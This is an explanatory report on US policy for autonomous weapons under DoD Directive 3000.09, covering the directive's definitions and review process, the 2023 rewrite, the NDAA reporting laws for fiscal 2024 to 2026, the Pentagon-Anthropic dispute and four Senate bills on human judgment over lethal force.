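# The Senate Armed Services Committee and US policy on autonomous weapons under DoD Directive 3000.09

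## What Directive 3000.09 requires, and what changed in January 2023

The Senate Armed Services Committee is the Senate's standing committee on military affairs. It oversees the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025), questions its leaders at hearings and considers the president's nominees for the department's senior posts. Each year it writes the Senate's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes the department's spending. The committee amends and votes on its draft in a session called a markup, and the House Armed Services Committee does the same with its own draft. Both chambers must then pass the same text, which becomes law if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

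The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is one of the few bills that pass every year, so members of Congress use it to carry policy that might never get a vote by itself. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) gives the example of the Nunn-Lugar program, a major nonproliferation effort that began as a proposed amendment to the defense bill. The fiscal 2019 act effectively stopped the government from using equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

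A Pentagon directive is weaker than a statute. The deputy secretary of defense signs it, and it binds the whole department, including the military services and combatant commands, but a later deputy secretary can rewrite or cancel it without a vote in Congress. Congress has required only that the Pentagon report such changes. It could also write any part of the policy into statute, and changing that part would then take a new law. Ashton Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks signed its replacement on January 25, 2023. So far as the public record shows, the 2023 text is still in force in early December 2026, although a presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days.

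### The definitions

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting targets, not by technical sophistication, as Kelley Sayler notes in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive, formally titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator."

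An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can also select and engage targets without further human input, but its design lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Sayler, like many analysts, calls this type "human on the loop" and reserves "human out of the loop" for full autonomy. The directive's glossary treats supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones, so a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it.

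A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It can still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the selected target. Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous, provided crews use them in ways that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, detects only what the operator chose. The glossary defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class of target or a type such as one model of tank.

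These rules apply to both lethal and non-lethal force, but not to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides manually.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central standard is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate." In a 2018 white paper that Sayler quotes, the US government called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, domains of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

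In Sayler's reading, judgment means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and determine that its use will comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, but they don't have to steer it. Sayler is blunter in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), written during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models. According to that report, a person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. The standard therefore does not require a person to approve each engagement before the weapon fires (a "human in the loop").

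Pentagon officials have sometimes described the policy differently. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle "to authorize the engagement." *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says "he is simply wrong." In June 2026, a defense official repeated the claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, telling the news outlet that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop."

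The directive's text supports Sayler. It defines a class of weapons that engage targets with no further human input and sets out a procedure for approving them, which would be pointless if a person had to consent to every engagement. The official may have meant only that someone always decides to launch the weapon. That is true under the directive, but it assures much less than the phrase suggests.

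The directive places the human decision early and requires the weapon to stay within its limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or obtain more operator input. Its controls must show trained operators which actions they perform and which the system will perform.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon. According to Lawfare, it only sets out when a system with enough autonomy needs an extra layer of review. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups had thought the 2012 text was cover for a hidden stock of killer robots, while many at the Pentagon thought it prohibited autonomous weapons altogether.

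### The senior review

That extra layer is the senior review. Most new autonomous weapons must pass it twice, on top of the ordinary acquisition process.

The first review comes before formal development, so early research and prototypes can go ahead without it. For the largest programs that point is Milestone B in the acquisition system, and for others it follows the preliminary design review. The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and minimizes the probability and consequences of failure. They also check for a realistic test plan, a preliminary legal review and, if the weapon contains AI, a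 plan for meeting the department's AI ethical principles.

The second review comes before fielding, which means operational use rather than tests, exercises or experiments. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the other two reviewers stay the same. Plans were enough for the first review, but the three officials must now confirm that the weapon's performance has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Training, doctrine and a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and data must be in place, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

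A later version of an approved system goes through both reviews again if it differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review and go through normal acquisition channels:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attack, and that engage only materiel (equipment, not people).
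3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. The 2012 text gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

Even when a weapon needs review, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement in cases of "urgent military need" at the request of any of the four officials who sit on the two panels. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The NDAA for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it issues a waiver.

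It is hard to say how often the department has used the senior review. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. The outlet inferred that either no program had met the conditions for review or the department had waived it for those that did. After the directive's rewrite, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

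### A loitering munition and a ship's gun

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The commander limits the search to a box ten kilometers on a side and to forty minutes. The drone then looks for mobile air-defense radars and attacks the first one its onboard software recognizes.

The munition is an autonomous weapon system because no one has selected a particular radar, only a type of target, "air-defense radars." If an operator had designated one radar beforehand and left the drone to wait for a good moment to strike, the weapon would be semi-autonomous. The Council on Foreign Relations made the same distinction before the 2023 rewrite. Building both modes into one drone would not let the Army avoid the review, because a weapon with any autonomous mode counts as autonomous for that purpose. The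 munition doesn't qualify for an exemption either. Its targets are materiel, but it attacks them with explosives and is not used for defense.

The Army therefore submits the design before formal development. The first panel would presumably ask what the drone does when its forty minutes run out, whether jamming could send it outside the box, and how the software distinguishes a military radar from a civilian one. If all three officials approve, the Army builds the weapon, tests it against decoys and countermeasures, and takes the results to the second panel. If a software update later adds missile launchers to the target list, the Army would probably have to start over, because the set of targets has changed.

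Suppose a war begins before the second panel has met. The under secretary for acquisition requests a waiver, the deputy secretary grants it, and the Army fields the drone without the panel's approval. By its terms, the waiver clause covers only the senior review. The duties to test the weapon, train its operators and obey the law of war still apply, but no senior panel has checked that they were met.

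Unlike the drone, a new gun like the Navy's Close-In Weapon System would be exempt from review by the senior panels. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn list this shipboard gun among the systems of the 1980s that can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. In that mode, it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, as the drone does. But a new gun of this kind would fall under the second exemption because it sits on a crewed ship, shoots at missiles rather than people, responds to sudden attacks, and has an operator who can stop it. Its program office would record why it was exempt.

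### What the 2023 rewrite changed

The Pentagon presented the new text as an update. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own news report, attributed the revision to technology, security conditions and the department's changed structure, and described the core as unchanged. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Comparison with the earlier version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012), supports that description for the main standard, the basic definitions and the two-stage review, and the differences are elsewhere in the directive.

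| Point | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers before development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman |
| Reviewers before fielding | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised defense of crewed installations and platforms, with no selection of people as targets | Adds networked defense and the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels; materiel targets only |
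| Waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
| AI | No provisions | Must follow the AI ethical principles |
| Advisory body | None | Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group |

The wider exemptions matter most in practice. The 2012 text required senior approval for a supervised gun protecting an uncrewed vessel. The 2023 text does not, and its exemption for uncrewed craft is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. A navy that plans to deploy more uncrewed ships will use that exemption often.

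Two deletions probably matter less than they appear to. Another part of the 2023 directive still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews, so a waiver removes the senior officials' check on those reviews, but not the reviews themselves. The directive also drops the flat rule against designing a semi-autonomous weapon to choose its own targets when it loses its radio link, but a drone designed that way has an autonomous mode and so still goes to senior review.

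Other edits loosen some requirements and tighten others. The 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the new one requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. Under the new text, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not to the lowest level possible. The review is stricter in that reviewers must now consider geographic limits, risks to non-targets and the speed of reprogramming. The department's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

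The working group includes representatives of the policy, research, acquisition, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff. It supports the reviewers and, on request, tells a program whether it needs a review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense (2023) that the clearer procedure was "meant to give a green light" to commanders and project managers, who would now know which requirements they had to meet. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed with the Pentagon that the policy had not radically changed, and therefore judged it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

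### Whether the definitions are clear enough

Another revision has been ordered, and in July Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for tightening the existing terms. Tan's best example concerns the term "specific target group." A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The question is whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. If it does and breaks the law of war, Tan sees no clear way to decide whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

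Tan also worries about AI that gathers data and proposes courses of action before a weapon is used, and about networks in which autonomy is distributed rather than contained in a single weapon. Definitions built around "the weapon system" may not cover either case.

One argument for leaving the wording loose is that it has to cover a variety of weapons. A level of human involvement that suits a drone over a city makes no sense for a gun with seconds to stop a missile, and Tan acknowledges that US diplomats defended the vagueness of "appropriate" on this ground in 2016. Horowitz told NOTUS that his office had drafted the 2023 text to adapt to new technology. He and Kahn attribute much of the confusion to people who want a yes-or-no answer when autonomy is a matter of degree. They also distinguish software that recommends targets from weapons, because humans decide whether to act on the recommendation.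 On that view, Tan's second complaint is about the directive's scope, and a sharper definition of autonomy would not fix it.

Tan's tank problem is harder to dismiss, but the 2023 glossary resolves more of it than Tan acknowledges. Under the glossary, a type of target does not count as a "specific target group." A swarm that has lost the formation and searches the area for any tank of that model is therefore choosing its own targets, and a swarm built to do that needs the senior review. If the drones kept every tank in view as the formation broke up, the operator's original choice arguably still holds. In a more likely case between these two, the drones lose sight of the tanks for a few minutes and then find some that are probably the same ones. The directive has no rule for how certain that match must be.

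## What the Pentagon must report to Congress: the defense acts for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026

Since December 2023 the Pentagon has had to brief four congressional committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The defense act for fiscal 2025 added a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for fiscal 2026 added a notice of waivers. None of these laws limits what the Pentagon may build or field.

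The information goes to the congressional defense committees, meaning the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. All three provisions began as amendments by Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee, and the Senate accepted them when it passed each year's final text.

| | Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | Fiscal 2026, section 1061 |
|---|---|---|---|
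| Trigger | A change to the directive | The end of each year | A waiver under the directive |
| Form | Briefing | Report | Written notice |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | December 31, starting in 2025 | 30 days after the waiver |
| Contents | The change and the reasons for it | Lists of weapons approved, waived, under review and not approved | Reason, description of the weapon, expected duration |
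| Classification | No rule | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex |
| End date | None | December 31, 2029 | None |

### Changes to the directive

The fiscal 2024 provision is a single sentence that requires "a briefing" from the secretary of defense, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), part of an online archive of AI laws. The Congressional Research Service paraphrases this as a duty to "notify" the committees, which could suggest a letter. A briefing can be entirely oral, so the committees may have no document to consult later unless they ask for one. The briefing also comes after the directive has been changed, so Congress sees a draft only if the department chooses to share it.

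The sentence in the fiscal 2024 act covers a modification to "Directive 3000.09" but does not mention a successor. If the Pentagon canceled the directive and moved its rules into a document with another number, a lawyer could argue that it owed no briefing. The argument is weak, since replacing a policy surely modifies it, and the Pentagon would annoy the committees that control its budget by making it. Congress still closed the loophole in the two later laws by mentioning a successor.

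Andy Kim, then a House member from New Jersey, wrote the provision as a June 2023 amendment, which appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023). "En bloc" means the committee votes on a bundle of amendments at once, usually because neither party objects to them. Congress enacted the amendment's operative text word for word. The provision was section 266 of the House-passed bill, as posted by the U.S. Congress, so the negotiators with the Senate changed only its number.

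The briefing did not cover the more basic question of whether any weapon had entered the review process since the January rewrite. As the bill neared passage, DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023) reported that the Pentagon had not verified whether any had.

### The yearly lists

In May 2024, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment requiring annual reports on how the Pentagon approved lethal autonomous weapons and waived reviews of them. The House Armed Services Committee (2024) listed it in a package with amendments on unrelated subjects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA*, the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final text without a conference committee, and they kept the reporting requirement.

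The enacted version, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, requires four lists of lethal autonomous weapon systems:

1. Weapons that senior officials have approved for use under the directive, with the dates.
2. Weapons that received a waiver of the senior review, with the dates.
3. Weapons under review.
4. Weapons that failed to win approval during review.

The first report covers whatever earlier period the secretary considers relevant. Each later report covers only the time since the previous one.

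The section calls for a report on "approval and deployment," but none of the four lists has to show where the military has deployed a weapon, how many it has, or whether anyone has used it. A ship's gun that is exempt from senior review does not go to the officials whose approvals the Pentagon must list, so the Pentagon does not have to list it. The section does not cover non-lethal weapons. A weapon that has passed its first review but is still in development is not yet approved "for use," so it could be missing from all four lists for years unless the Pentagon counts it as still under review. The Pentagon must name the weapons that officials reject but does not have to give the reason.

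### The waiver notice

Under the yearly report, Congress could go almost twelve months without learning of a waiver. Jacobs proposed faster notice in July 2025. Her amendment, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #2* (2025), required written notice within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

Congress kept all of that and, before the bill passed in December, placed the notice requirement in the permanent code of federal law as section 130g of title 10. CustomsMobile's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* (2025) reproduces the codified text, which has no end date.

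Congress also extended the yearly lists to legal reviews. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the Pentagon must list weapons that received a waiver of "any legal review," as well as those that are undergoing a legal review or were not approved in one. That could matter because the 2023 rewrite dropped the explicit bar on waiving the legal review. If the department ever treats a waiver as covering the legal review too, it will have to tell the committees.

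The House passed the fiscal 2026 defense act 312 to 112, the Senate passed it 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Rep. Sara Jacobs voted against it, but her office's press release, *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against FY26 NDAA*, listed the waiver notice among the act's gains for oversight.

The 30-day deadline is slow compared with those in similar laws. A nearby section of the U.S. Code on sensitive military operations, published on GovInfo, requires the secretary to send written notice "promptly." For cyber weapons, which the directive does not cover, the secretary must notify the same committees within 48 hours when a military department uses an approved weapon and must report quarterly on legal reviews, according to PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Cyber Weapons* (2026). The autonomous weapons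 laws do not require notice of use.

### A waiver issued on March 1

In one hypothetical case, war breaks out before the second panel has met on the Army's loitering munition from the previous section, the drone that searches a set area for air-defense radars. The deputy secretary waives the review on March 1, 2027, and the Pentagon expects the waiver to last six months. The war is still going on in late August, and the deputy secretary extends the waiver until the fighting ends, which turns out to be in 2029.

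| Date | Event | What the Pentagon must tell the committees |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The deputy secretary issues the waiver and the Army can field the drone | Nothing yet |
| March 31, 2027 | Deadline for the notice | The reason, a description of the drone and the expected six months |
| Late August 2027 | The deputy secretary extends the waiver | Nothing, if the extension is not a new waiver |
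| December 31, 2027 | Yearly report | The drone received a waiver on March 1 |
| December 31, 2028 | Yearly report | Possibly nothing, because the waiver predates the period covered |

The drone could have been in combat for a month by the time the notice is due. A three-week waiver could begin and end before the committees learn of it.

The extension is the bigger problem. Basumallik and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, point out that section 1061 requires no update when a waiver outlasts the duration the Pentagon first gave, and that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the yearly reports. In this example, a senator who read every document the Pentagon had to send could reasonably believe in 2028 that the waiver had ended the previous September. They recommend requiring a notice of each extension and regular updates on any waiver with no end date.

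The Pentagon might decide that an extension is legally a new waiver, which would restart the 30-day period. The statute leaves this open. It refers only to the date on which "the waiver is issued," and the department would interpret those words itself.

These three laws would never require the Pentagon to tell the committees how many of the drones the Army bought, where it sent them, what they hit, whether they malfunctioned, what testing the Pentagon had skipped or when the waiver ended. If the second panel finally met and approved the drone, the next yearly report would list the approval and its date. Other laws may require the Pentagon to disclose some of this information, and members can ask for it, but they would need to know that there was something to ask about.

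### What is known of compliance

Very little about this reporting is public. The last known change to the directive came in January 2023, eleven months before Congress required briefings, so no publicly known event has triggered a briefing. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until September 3, 2026 to update the directive again. If the Pentagon made that update without announcing it, a briefing was due within 30 days.

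The first yearly report was due on December 31, 2025, and the second is due at the end of this month. No report, waiver notice or official list of approved weapons appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service updated its primer in March 2026, almost three months after the first deadline, and described the reporting requirement without mentioning any report. The primer also noted that senior defense officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024), published when Congress was about to pass the requirement, had already described officials as "tight-lipped" about which systems had undergone review.

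People outside the committees cannot tell whether the Pentagon has complied with the reporting requirements. The statutes require it to inform the committees, not the public, and an unclassified report can stay in a committee's files indefinitely. The department may have delivered everything on time. It may also have issued no waivers, in which case it owed no notices.

### Whether reporting is enough

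The waiver is for emergencies, and notifying Congress afterward does not slow the Pentagon down. A classified annex lets the committees learn what a weapon does without revealing it to an enemy. Reporting also suits a Congress that does not yet know how the policy works in practice. If the Pentagon has approved two weapons and granted no waivers, it would be odd for Congress to start by restricting waivers. Basumallik and colleagues consider the three provisions a good example of Congress building on earlier requirements as an issue becomes more prominent. They are open to writing some of the directive into statute but worry that fixed rules could prove too rigid or go out of date. They suggest allowing waivers and having the rules expire after a year or two.

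Others want Congress to restrict the weapons now. Carson, Steinhauser and Beall (2026), who lead three AI advocacy groups, wrote to both armed services committees in June asking for a law that "keeps humans in control of lethal decisions." They fear avoidable civilian deaths and uncontrolled escalation as adversaries develop autonomous weapons. Reports to Congress do not directly prevent either, and section 1061 gives the committees no power to reject a waiver, even if the reason given for it is weak.

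The committees can also call officials to testify, cut a program's funding, or change the law in the next defense bill. A Pentagon official who knows that four committees will receive the reason for a waiver may think harder before requesting one. How much this matters depends on whether anyone reads the notices and follows up, and the public record does not show whether anyone does.

The laws requiring reports on autonomous weapons also set no penalty if the Pentagon fails to submit them, although House members have proposed withholding money to enforce other requirements. The 2024 bundle that contained Jacobs's amendment also included one by Mark Alford of Missouri, which would have withheld a quarter of the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress received a report on fighter aircraft that Congress had required the year before. A year later, the bundle with the waiver notice included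 a similar proposal to withhold travel money from the defense secretary's office until the department made progress on its audits.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2026 bill directed the Pentagon to identify reporting requirements that had no end date and provided "little or no value," according to the committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*. The waiver notice has no end date, and it would have little value if it were two lines long and nobody followed up on it. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Omar, 2026), proposed in June 2026, would make the yearly report more substantial by adding an assessment of how the weapons are reviewed. Its stated aim is to improve oversight of "human command responsibility."

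The need for speed and secrecy justifies letting the Pentagon act first and explain within a month, and keeping a weapon's details in an annex, but not letting it extend a waiver for two years without telling anyone. By the time of an extension, the emergency is six months old, and a short notice with a classified annex would delay nothing.

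## What senators have proposed and argued on human judgment over force

At General Paul Selva's July 2017 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing for renomination as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Senator Gary Peters asked him about Directive 3000.09. Peters, a Michigan Democrat, thought the policy was due to expire that year. According to the hearing transcript, he also told Selva that the Pentagon would not let a machine take lethal action without a human operator "in the decision-making loop." He warned that Russia wanted AI-directed weapons that could identify and engage targets, and that adversaries often ignored the moral questions.

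Selva predicted a "raucous debate" in the department over taking people out of the decision to kill. He favored keeping the restriction against doing so, because Americans "take our values to war" and because the law of war requires proportionate and discriminate attacks. He added that the Pentagon should still study such weapons so that it could find and exploit their weaknesses.

The restriction they were discussing did not exist. Like its 2023 replacement, the 2012 directive then in force did not require a human in the loop. A senator who relied on this exchange would have thought that Pentagon policy already required one.

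### The dispute with Anthropic

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies that supply AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then cut ties with the company and designated it a supply chain risk.

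Anthropic feared that the Pentagon wanted fully autonomous weapons, but Pentagon official Sean Parnell said the department did not want to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement," according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. "Human involvement" is vague, however. A commander who launches a drone is involved even if the drone later picks its own target, so Parnell's statement does not rule out weapons that Anthropic would call fully autonomous.

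The contract terms mattered to Congress because what counts as "lawful" depends on the law, and no statute specifically limited autonomous weapons. The directive still bound Pentagon officials, but the Pentagon could rewrite it. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat on the committee, told witnesses at a hearing that they had "really no guidelines" and "really no law," and blamed Congress. In May she said that a private company should not decide the rules and that Congress should set "left and right limits." On that view, Anthropic's safeguards and the directive were both substitutes for a law that Congress had not passed.

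### Ernst's warning about the directive

The committee's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities took up the Pentagon's science budget on May 19. Joni Ernst, the Iowa Republican who chairs it, pointed to a request to raise the Defense Autonomous Working Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, an increase of more than 240 times. The group's job is to develop and field large numbers of uncrewed systems quickly. (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* has Ernst calling it the "Warfare Group.")

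Ernst said the Pentagon's "policy architecture really has to scale with it," and that "this is where we probably lag behind," according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). She was particularly worried that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate."

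Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating." He cited new capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. He argued that autonomous systems carry different levels of risk, giving examples that ranged from clearing mines to stopping Chinese hypersonic missiles from space. He also predicted that the policy would change "more frequently than it has in the past," according to Army Times.

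This was less of an agreement than it sounds. Michael is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a much larger budget could send him many more of them. He could respond by adding reviewers or exemptions, and either would count as updating the policy. In the remarks Army Times reported, Ernst did not say which she wanted. If the policy changes often, the committees would get a briefing after each change under the 2023 reporting law, but not a vote.

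### Four bills

Four Democrats introduced their own bills. Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4113, on March 17. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York followed with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4656, on June 2. Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4682, on June 4, and Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4697, on June 8.

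The Senate referred all four to the Armed Services Committee. Slotkin, Gillibrand and Kelly sit on the committee, but Schiff does not, so he had no vote in its markup.

| | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Kelly | Schiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous weapon can | No definition | "select and engage" targets | "select and engage" targets | "identify, select, or engage" targets |
| Human role | Appropriate judgment and supervision over lethal force | Appropriate judgment, and an accountable person able to stop the system | Ability to understand, supervise, and intervene in or end the use of force, with exceptions for design | A designated commander with ultimate discretion, judgment and control |
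| Weapons prohibited | Lethal use without that judgment and supervision | All autonomous weapons outside listed exceptions | Unsupervised weapons that the test director has not certified | No general ban, but uncrewed weapons may not pick new targets after losing communications |
| AI and nuclear weapons | No AI in executing a launch | No AI in executing a launch or selecting targets | No provision | No removing people from the decision |
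| Waiver | By the secretary, for up to a year, renewable | None, but Congress can approve a weapon for three years | None | None |
| Main reports to Congress | Within 5 days of a waiver | 30 days before fielding an excepted weapon | Every six months, ending after six years | Every six months |

*Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), a press release from Sen. Elissa Slotkin's office, describes a stricter limit than her bill contains. It describes a ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization." The bill prohibits using AI in lethal force by these weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision." Most of that phrase comes from DoD Directive 3000.09, under which human judgment in the decision to launch can be enough. The bill adds "supervision" but does not say whether someone must watch each engagement. It also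 ties other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the directive "dated January 25, 2023," so the Pentagon would apparently remain bound by that text even if it rewrote the directive.

Her waiver is much stricter than the directive's. The secretary must sign it personally and certify to Congress that extraordinary circumstances require it. Each renewal needs the same certification, so the Pentagon could not quietly extend a six-month waiver for years, which current law may allow. The secretary must also certify that the weapon is no more likely to depart from the commander's intent than trained operators doing the same job in the same conditions. That requires a documented error rate for those operators, which may not exist.

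The error-rate test is also hard to reconcile with Slotkin's own case for the bill. The Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that people must "retain accountability" for decisions to use lethal force. A machine can match a trained crew's accuracy without anyone being accountable for what it hits. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could give up human judgment for a year by certifying that the weapon is accurate enough, without naming anyone accountable for its strikes.

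Gillibrand's bill is the strictest. It bans developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, except for roughly the same weapons that the directive exempts from senior review. Most weapons that now need three officials' approval would instead need an act of Congress. A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel would also need one. The 2023 directive exempts it from senior review, but the bill exempts such guns only when they protect platforms with people aboard or installations with personnel.

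To request approval, the secretary would have to explain to the armed services committees why semi-autonomous weapons or a human in the loop could not do the job. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its missions. If a member introduced the resolution on the last permitted day, 30 days after the request, and the committee did not act, the resolution would reach the Senate calendar 20 days later. Debate could last at most ten hours, but the bill sets no deadline for starting it. The bill also bans development, but the prescribed resolution approves only "operational deployment," so it is unclear how the Pentagon could build and test a weapon before asking to deploy it.

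Kelly's bill would let the Pentagon keep building autonomous weapons but give its chief weapons tester, the director of operational test and evaluation, a veto over fielding unsupervised ones. The director would have to certify each weapon after testers had tried to jam, spoof and manipulate it, and significant software updates would require retesting. According to Liang, the administration's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds. An underfunded office could delay good weapons or approve bad ones after too little testing.

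Kelly's proposal would require the Pentagon to summarize, twice a year, the autonomous weapons it has "in development or fielded," including those the current yearly lists can omit. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, modeled on aviation safety reporting, and let operators report unreliable weapons without fear of reprisal.

The weak point in Kelly's bill is its repeated requirement that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon "when appropriate given system design." The design rules also apply only as far as practicable. In *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who introduced similar legislation in the House, said that an operator could "always" oversee, override or shut down the weapon, but the Senate text does not guarantee that. A manufacturer could build a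 drone with no radio link and argue that the design makes intervention inappropriate.

Schiff's bill would write the two-stage senior review into law, with no waiver, and apply it to some weapons the directive exempts. A supervised defensive gun, for example, would need review if its engagement zone included a densely populated area. The Pentagon would also name a commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That could be a general far from the fighting, who would know far less about the attack than the officer who chose the search area.

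Schiff's bill also covers weapons already in service. The Pentagon would have to review them within a year of enactment and immediately stop using any whose compliance it could not attest to. Yet the plan for fixing such a weapon may include a justification for "continued use," and the bill does not reconcile this with the requirement to stop using it.

### "Identify, select, or engage"

Gillibrand's definition of an autonomous weapon is essentially the directive's, a weapon that can "select and engage" targets by itself. Schiff's definition covers one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets, so a weapon that does any one of these things by itself would count as autonomous.

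| System | Schiff's definition | Gillibrand's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that finds and attacks a radar no one has selected | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Armed drone that identifies tanks, then waits for an operator to choose one | Autonomous, because it identifies | Semi-autonomous |
| Homing missile that steers itself to a target an operator chose | Autonomous, because it engages | Semi-autonomous |
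| Weapon-system component that only identifies targets | Autonomous, but exempt from most of the bill | Not autonomous |
| Stand-alone software that recommends targets to headquarters staff | Not a weapon system | Not a weapon system |

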